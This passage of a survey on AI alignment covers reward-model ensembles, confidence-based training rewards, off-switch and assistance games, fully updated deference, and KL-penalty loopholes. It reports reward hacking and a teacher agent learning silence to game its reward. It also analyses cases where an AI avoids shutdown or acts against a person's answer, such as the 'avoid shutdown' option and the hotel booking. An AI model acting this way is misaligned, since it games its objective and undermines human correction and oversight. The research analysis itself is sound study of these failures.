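| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

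Ensembles helped, and more varied ones helped more. The choice of rule for combining their members' outputs made little difference, and the plain mean was usually among the best.

Eisenstein and colleagues then read what the optimized models wrote and found faults that no ensemble had prevented. An assistant trained to be helpful formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances for error. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

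An ensemble's uncertainty estimate may be high near the boundary between good and bad examples but too low far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Dropout probably has the same weakness. If the estimates do fail far from the training data, optimization moves a model towards the region where they are worst.

Afrin and Shihab's own test also found a benefit from ensembles but not from cautious rules. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. The two cautious rules, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty, each gave 13, and the best single reward model gave 9. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear, and the small model was right only 3% of the time, so larger or more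 capable systems could give different results. Averaged over all possible panels, using five reward models instead of one improved the choices slightly and clearly reduced how much the winning score overstated quality.

### Converging on the wrong reward

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which a large enough ensemble would solve the problem. The conditions apply to training with a KL penalty of strength λ. Ideally, such training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

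This makes a model very sensitive to errors in the reward. If two replies are equally good and equally probable at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by a point, ideal training with λ = 1 makes the overrated reply 2.7 times as probable as the other. With λ = 0.5 it becomes 7.4 times as probable, and with λ = 0.1 about 22,000 times.

Suppose developers train n reward models with the same procedure, and let r̄ be the average reward over all the runs that procedure could produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimizing against the ensemble's mean approaches the result of optimizing against r̄ at a rate of 1/√n, so 500 reward models would come about ten times closer than five. Adding models therefore helps if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges on the behaviour that the biased reward favours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this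 to explain the faults that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Their theorem assumes ideal training and the plain mean, and they do not test ensembles experimentally.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has argued more generally that epistemic uncertainty, as the machine-learning literature uses the term, leaves out any doubt about whether the training procedure was the right one. It is small when models trained by that procedure converge on the same answer. In the theorem's terms, an ensemble's spread measures how far individual reward models fall from r̄, whereas misalignment depends on how far r̄ is from what people wanted.

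For example, Gleave and Irving recount an early attempt to train a summarizer on 60,000 human comparisons, in which the model learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. The developers thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copies because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. A thousand reward models trained on those comparisons would probably have agreed that copying was good, and another 60,000 hurried comparisons would have made them agree more closely.

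Comparisons made with more time might have corrected the fault, so it was a gap in knowledge. It was epistemic in the broad sense that Young's example requires, where only data from a different source can help. But an ensemble measures only the uncertainty that remains after its own training. Developers could make it capture more by training members on labels collected under different instructions or time limits, but they would first have to suspect that these conditions mattered.

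Steiner compares alignment to communication. People try to convey something to a system through its data and design, and the system should be unsure how to interpret them. Steiner concedes that it isn't clear what this uncertainty should look like in practice.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some researchers now train language models to reason by rewarding confidence directly, because this requires no answer key. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes several such rewards, including low entropy over the next token and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. All favour a model that concentrates its probability on few outputs. Researchers have also rewarded low semantic entropy and agreement between a model's repeated answers.

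These experiments are a severe test for any safeguard based on abstention, because training acts on the same quantity that the threshold reads.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked well. On all three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems was about double its starting accuracy, and on two of them it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers.

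On the hardest set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At about the same time, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward, because the reward is based on how well the model's answers agree with each other.

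*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. Repeated sampling would show this disagreement, and an uncertainty threshold could flag it. After enough of this training, the model gives the wrong answer every time, so there is no disagreement left to flag.

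A confident error of this sort need not come from ignorance. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, trained by majority vote on science questions, that answered "0" to a problem about a sugar solution and to another about a spinning wheel. Both times, the correct result appeared in its written reasoning, but the model replaced it with "0" in the final answer. The model's answers were as consistent as they could be, and it earned full reward on both problems. This looks more like competent pursuit of the wrong objective than a reliability failure.

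Accuracy can also stay high while the uncertainty estimate stops being useful. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single mathematics contest, accuracy stayed high, but the model's repeated attempts at nearly every problem ended up agreeing on one answer. Agreement was then almost useless for telling which answers were right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that, for a different model on the same contest, agreement rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

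*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar loss in programming tasks. Rewarding self-certainty raised a model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs and shrank the gap between them. A confidence threshold chosen before such training would let more incorrect programs through afterwards.

The results are not all bad. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the danger of rewarding a model's average certainty across all its tokens. Certainty kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero for two of three models. They then tried a more selective reward, which ranks the tokens in each answer by certainty and compares answers at several points in the ranking. An answer has to be more certain than most of its rivals at many of these points, so it can't win through a few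 extremely confident tokens.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. For training on average certainty and on true answers, the researchers used labelled problems to pick the best point in training. The results for the selective reward are from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Average certainty, best point | Selective certainty, end of training | True answers, best point |
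|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

For the two Qwen models, selective certainty even beat training on the true answers. Confidence can evidently be a useful training signal when it already tends to accompany correct answers and the reward is hard to game. But the models are small, the problems have definite solutions, and the reward still compares a model's answers only with one another.

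*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain the successes of such training but acknowledges that the field has not settled when it works. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness, even with safeguards that step in before a wrong majority takes over.

Developers can create the same pressure without rewarding confidence directly, for example if a system loses points whenever it asks for help.

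### More diverse ensembles and rival readings

The usual response to shared errors is to make the members of an ensemble more different. Gleave and Irving recommended training several separate language models, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this. But pretraining is the most expensive part of building a language model, and using five pretraining runs improved the result from 87.3% to 90%. Those runs also used the same architecture and the same kinds of text, and the reward models learned from the same labels. Members that differed in these ways too would probably share fewer errors, though they would still share any that came from what all their labellers mistakenly wanted or failed to notice.

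Some ways to add variety take less compute. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of one network into eight "experts", trained them on preference data so that they specialized, and merged them into a single reward model. During reinforcement learning, the merged models mostly achieved higher true scores than ensembles of four ordinary reward models, whichever rule combined the ensemble's scores. The true scores still declined after their peak, so some reward hacking remained. These "true" scores came from a model trained on the same preference data, so the test could not detect a bias in that data. Merging the experts may produce a better reward model, but it leaves only one score, so a person has no disagreement to inspect.

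Random variation produces rival interpretations only by luck. A more deliberate method would train ensemble members to fit the labelled examples equally well while disagreeing as much as possible on other inputs. Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on CoinRun, where it separated "reach the end of the level" from "get the coin".

For the summarizer, one member might learn that people like summaries that copy the opening, and another might learn that people like accurate summaries. The two would disagree about an article with a misleading opening, and a person could resolve the disagreement by judging one pair of summaries. This gets around the limit on disagreement by assuming that one of the interpretations the method finds is the intended one.

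The method must also limit which interpretations it considers. Any finite set of examples fits an enormous number of them, most of them absurd, such as a preference for summaries with an even number of commas. If the method includes them all, the members disagree about everything and the system constantly asks for help, but if it keeps only the interpretations that seem natural, it may discard the right one. As in CoinRun, it also needs examples in which the interpretations favor different outcomes, and a person who can tell which outcome was intended. Even so, it addresses Steiner's objection more directly than extra random seeds do, because it looks for different meanings in the same data.

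### Checking quality from outside

Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that some outside information is necessary. When answers are easy to check, a small amount can be enough. Shafayat and colleagues found that labelling 1% of their hardest training set, about 170 problems, let them stop training near peak performance and avoid the collapse. They could also delay the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, or stabilize training by using fixed majority answers from the original model.

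A check has to come from a different source from the model it tests. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model as a judge, but it was trained on the same data as the reward models it judged. When they used a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those data, they found more reward hacking. A check also loses its independence if developers train against it, or try hundreds of systems and keep the one it scores highest, because they are then optimizing for its errors as well.

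Noise in the check can also make a good panel appear worse than a bad one. Suppose developers measure the panel with separate mistakes, whose mean has an error variance of 0.2, against an outside judge whose errors have a variance of 1. The measured variance is 1.2, and the extra 1 looks exactly like an error that all five judges share. This may affect Afrin and Shihab's own estimate that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, since they compared the models with a single learned judge.

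Their solution uses two outside judges. Developers calculate the panel's error relative to each judge, multiply the two results and average over many replies. If the outside judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, the noise cancels and the figure returns to 0.2. In simulations this worked almost perfectly.

The results were weaker with real judges. The rankings of two learned judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where replies that one judge ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. Even on mathematics, where the correct answers served as one of the two checks, 80 pairs of replies gave a guarantee too loose to be informative. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

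## Making the system uncertain about its own goal

An ensemble of reward models contains several guesses about what people want, but training usually combines them into one score, which the trained system then pursues as if it were right. Another proposal is to keep the system uncertain about what people want while it runs. Its task is to do what a person wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. A delivery robot designed this way would be unsure of the address as well as the route. If the customer ran out and reached for the off switch, the robot would treat that as evidence that it was at the wrong address.

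The best argument that uncertainty can address misalignment comes from making the system uncertain about its own goal. A robot that abstains only when it is uncertain will still go to the wrong address if it is confident that the address is right. Uncertainty about the goal is meant to reduce that confidence.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the idea to a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an act that would have some value U for a person. The person knows U and the robot does not, but the robot's aim is to get the person as much value as it can. It has three choices:

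- **Act at once**, bypassing the person. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Propose the act and wait.** The person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

If the person always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident the act is good. The robot can reason that if the person lets it continue, the act was good, and if the person switches it off, it has avoided doing harm.

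Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the act whenever it is bad.

People make mistakes, however. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the value of deferring for any pattern of human error. One multiplies the probability that the act is good by the chance that the person approves it and by the average gain, then does the same for bad acts and their average loss. If the person errs at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

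0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This beats acting at once only if e is below 1/3. The limit tightens quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the act is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | never |

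In the last row, deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so any chance of human error makes it worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences defers only to someone who never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses only the robot's beliefs, so a robot that is certain the act is worth +10 will bypass the person even if the true value is −20.

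For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here E[π′] measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with the act's true value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises the incentive, provided that the person's choices depend on what is good. If they don't, E[π′] is zero and the person's use of the off switch gives the robot no information about the act's value.

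In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Its uncertainty about its goal needs to be calibrated, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and too much doubt leaves it of little use.

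### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, which researchers first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a payoff that only the person knows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the framework's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

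The off switch is then one of many signals about what the human wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute over this approach, gives the example of a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stay. A robot with a fixed instruction would try to get past her, but one playing an assistance game would conclude that she doesn't want the children to go.

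Assistance games are hard to solve, though less so than before. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving them, which gave effective help in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Even a set that large may not include the right goal.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make that assumption false.

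In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on a person's preferences. The AI correctly treats the two values as equally likely. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the AI calculate the risky act's value as either 2 or 54. The faulty AI is just as uncertain about the person's preferences as a correct one would be, but it takes the risky act whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

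The loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the AI can earn in any other case. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty AI values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more.

The outcome improves if programmers hard-code the AI to obey the switch. The person can then order the safe act and switch the AI off if it disobeys, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the AI can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes it and the loss returns. Carey also considered rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward led even the correct version to shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly offset what the AI lost by shutting down left it indifferent once it reached the switch, so the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch was enough to make it do so.

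Another of Carey's examples resembles the CoinRun agent, whose decisions the coin barely influenced. An AI treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. It watches the person repeatedly choose the better one and, by its own classification, predicts these choices perfectly, but it keeps performing the worse one. A test of how well the AI predicts people would not reveal the fault.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior. Carey calls for a small module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system. The system should also have a slight reason to keep the module. Carey thought such a module was feasible but did not build one.

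Programmers can find sign errors, but the model that links what people do to what they want is harder to get right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the most common models assume people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often, and that real behaviour is much more complicated. They derived how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before a system draws wrong conclusions about preferences. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), seeks necessary and sufficient conditions covering every kind of departure.

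A system that assumes people choose what is best for them may infer that a writer who spends all day drafting and deleting the same article enjoys deleting articles. More data of the same kind would only make the system more certain of this mistake, as it would for the summarizer trained on hurried comparisons.

### Fully updated deference

Doubt about the goal is also temporary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, they wrote, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

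Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and no single outcome is nearly ideal for all three. The AI starts to favour U₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

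As an invented example, suppose the AI can score 100 on one function and 0 on the other two by pursuing that function alone. It can also score 50 on both U₂ and U₃ by compromising. People, left to themselves, would score 70 on whichever function is correct.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
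| Shut down and leave matters to people | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is correct, then pursue it | 90 |

Given only the first five options, the AI shuts down because people know which goal is correct, and that outweighs what it considers its greater skill at achieving any particular goal. The sixth option removes people's advantage. The score of 90 is based on the AI identifying the right function nine times in ten, which is plausible because it believes that people's behaviour depends on the correct function. Without that belief, it would have had no reason to shut down for them.

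If the AI can foresee that it will one day know enough to stop deferring, it has a reason to protect itself now, before it has finished learning.

Making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help either, because an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if it had a known reward equal to the average of the possibilities. A participant in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly says that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still information to gain.

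*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* illustrates the problem by extending the off-switch game to 100 rounds and giving the robot two possible acts. (Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.) The robot proposes one act in the first round, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other act.

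This version is easy to fix. If the person can also answer "wait", an instruction to shut down implies that the other act is no good either, and the robot has no reason to resist. The post points out that the disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the act the person rejected, which is somewhat reassuring when waiting does no harm.

### How strong the objection is

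Critics of the fully updated deference objection argue that an AI's refusal to shut down is harmful only if the AI is mistaken. If its prior gave the true utility function some probability and it learns properly, it is right to think that it can do better than people would without it. If its prior excluded the true function, as in Carey's example, the problem is the prior. On their view, full updating is not a separate problem in either case.

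That seems logically correct, but it gives up much of the proposal's appeal. Many researchers wanted a system that people could correct because they expected to get its values wrong. If its willingness to accept correction depends on a good prior, someone still has to specify a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. This would be difficult even with a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, because the procedure would have to separate the person's values from their mistakes. Uncertainty about the goal can keep an AI open to correction for a while if the AI is still far from having all the evidence, or if models of human error improve as fast as AI does.

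The 2022 blog post led to an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post illustrated the objection with an AI that learns people's favourite colour and then fills the universe with paperclips of that colour. Russell answered that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to every goal that didn't involve paperclips. He added that if the prior were slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be far better off than without the AI.

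Russell also questioned the sixth option, "keep observing", because observing is itself an act that might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless, the AI would have reason to propose it and wait for approval, as with any other act.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have settled far from human values by then. He accepted that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, and that looking for one is therefore progress towards an AI that never needs correcting, but such a rule would not make a faulty AI correctable.

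*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* centers on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure refers to the value people receive, and a small error in the model doesn't guarantee a small loss of value. If an AI's model included a thousand things people need but left out breathable air, it would be nearly complete, but the outcome the AI ranked highest could still be lethal. Neither side offered evidence of how large the errors would be in practice. Without that evidence, relying on goal uncertainty to protect against a badly wrong prior would be unwise.

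### Deferring to someone the system can misread

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deference can fail even before the system has learned all it can. In the paper's example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. On average, booking without asking is worth 40 and deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks.

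Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer but won't necessarily defer to it. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, Rob still sees about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and Rob books the hotel despite her answer.

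Rob's behaviour is sensible if the prior is sensible. But designers turned to goal uncertainty because they could not specify the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think the right prior would be easier to specify. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI considers a remedy for climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and a sufficiently confident AI would go ahead without asking.

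Neth also argues that an AI might not value learning at all. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update exactly. Attempts to prove that an AI will defer therefore face a dilemma, because a guarantee based on strong assumptions may not apply to real systems, and weakening the assumptions to cover more systems leaves little guaranteed.

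A further difficulty arises even if the person never errs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

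| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best plan for both of them, the AI therefore bypasses the person half the time.

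If the AI could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could safely make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This is a serious limitation, because advanced AI systems are likely to know many things that their supervisors don't.

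Some researchers are looking for ways to make an AI defer to humans without relying on uncertainty about its goal. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thornley, who wrote that paper, has since proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between longer and shorter runs, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives an agent several separate utilities, including one for keeping its off switch working. It also proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent, so an AI that always obeys its off switch can still do harm before anyone presses it.

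### From disagreement between models to doubt about a goal

Dropout and ensembles measure how much a model's predictions vary, but in the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about what a person wants and believes that the person's reactions reveal it. A CoinRun agent's action probabilities represent neither that uncertainty nor that belief.

An ensemble of reward models comes closer, because each member can serve as a hypothesis about the goal. Suppose five reward models score a proposed act at +10, +10, +10, +10 and −20. If each model gets a fifth of the probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring to a faultless person is worth 8, as in the earlier example. But a system that maximizes the mean score and cannot ask will act, because 4 is more than the 0 it would get by not acting. If the five models share an error and all score the act at +10, even a system that can ask has no reason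 to wait for a person who might be wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues worked through a small example in which a robot has to learn how much butter a person likes in a risotto, only from comparisons such as that 6.5 units are better than 3.5. The robot uses a Gaussian process, a standard method that assigns probabilities to whole curves, to calculate a posterior over the person's utility at each amount of butter. When the robot comes up with a new recipe, it uses this posterior to decide whether to cook the recipe, do nothing or defer to the person. They confirm that such a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

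After 30 comparisons, the robot's average curve reproduced the person's preferences but not their utility. Faultless comparisons reveal which option is better but not by how much, and whether the robot should defer depends on the size of the difference. In the earlier example, if the bad outcome were worth −5 instead of −20, the person's choices would be the same, but the highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile would fall from 1/3 to 1/9. People's mistakes can reveal something about the size of these differences, because people confuse close options more often than distant ones, but using that information requires an accurate model of their mistakes.

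To turn an ordinary uncertainty estimate into doubt about a goal, a designer would therefore have to supply:

1. a set of possible goals that includes one close to what people want
2. a model of how people's choices and mistakes depend on their goals
3. a scale on which to compare gains and losses
4. a way of choosing between acting, asking and stopping that takes the answer's value into account (or a simpler rule, such as asking a mentor whenever the possible goals disagree)
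5. a system that actually makes its decisions this way

The last item is difficult with current methods. Developers train modern AI mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to improve a score. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* observes that this process has no natural place to insert doubt about the goal. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly, such as the search already used in AlphaZero and other game-playing systems.

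A designer could try to make an agent uncertain about its goal by putting a programmed module in charge of a trained network. In CoinRun, the module might give equal probability to "reach the coin" and "reach the wall", and block any move that served only one of them until a person said which goal was intended. But the network would still have learned to run to the right. The module would have to detect, before the agent passed the coin, that the next few steps were good for one goal and bad for the other. It could not rely on the network's activations for this if they contained little information about the coin.

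## Making the system ask before it acts on a doubtful case

In an assistance game, a system has to work out what people want. In a more modest design, the system copies a person its developers trust, and asks that person whenever it can't tell what they would do. The developers then need someone who reliably avoids the harm in question, but they don't need a theory of human values. They also need a rule for which doubts should make the system stop and ask, because ordinary Bayesian doubt can make things worse.

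### How honest doubt becomes a loophole

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty usually keeps a chatbot close to its starting model, which researchers call the base policy. That model has learned to predict human text, so it is a rough imitation of people. Summed over the possible acts a, the penalty is

KL(agent‖base) = Σ agent(a) × ln(agent(a) / base(a))

and its unit is the nat. If the base policy gives an act a probability of one in a thousand and the agent always performs it, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy rules the act out completely, the penalty is infinite.

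A penalty for straying from a real person would therefore forbid anything that person never does, but developers have only an imitation of the person. Suppose a courier would never force a locked gate, and an imitator that has never seen the courier at one gives forcing it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is excellent, and the imitator is right to be uncertain. But an agent penalized for straying from this imitation would incur only a finite penalty, 6.9 nats, for forcing the gate.

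In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that this loophole is large. They studied an idealized Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the person's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability.

We can add a clause to any of these programs that makes it do whatever earns a nearly maximal reward once some event has happened. Until then, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data from before the event changes their relative probability. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the altered program stays at least about a billionth as probable as the original. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the clause incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues.

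By the theorem, after any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the best possible reward while keeping its KL penalty within a limit. That limit is a small constant plus the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the goal, the event, and a number that sets how close to optimal the policy comes. The amount of training data doesn't appear in it. More data can only leave fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

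The result matters if the reward is imperfect and the highest rewards require something people would hate, such as taking control of the reward signal. It shows that a low-penalty policy of this kind exists, but not that training would find it. No computer can run the ideal imitator, but the paper argues that it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully.

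### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral, without any chatbot training, played the student and also served as the base policy. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation instead of the usual per-token penalty.

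With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student replied with nothing, which was scored as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. Later ones used almost none, because a model continuing a transcript of blank lines assigns high probability to more blank lines. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it used the same strategy only some of the time.

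Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. The researchers thought it implausible that even that share of real conversations had a teacher who repeatedly answered with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than its penalty indicated. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total budget did not reduce the share of silences. A small penalty per token therefore offers little reassurance when the conversation is long.

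The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour, and the imitator did not readily rule it out, as the argument predicts. But the theorem also relies on reward-seeking plans being simple because they are optimal. The experiment didn't show that, and its outcome was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. The researchers also did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent had learned too little.

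### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

The loophole comes from averaging over hypotheses, because an average leaves some probability on anything that one of them allows. The imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) instead considers only the leading hypotheses about the person it copies, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

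Suppose a delivery robot that has been copying the courier meets its first locked gate, and three hypotheses about the courier remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Turn back | Wait | Force the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would force the gate 8% of the time, so an agent that used it as a base policy could force the gate for a penalty of ln(1/0.08), about 2.5 nats. The cautious imitator never forces the gate on its own. It turns back 10% of the time, waits 10% of the time, and asks the courier the other 80%.

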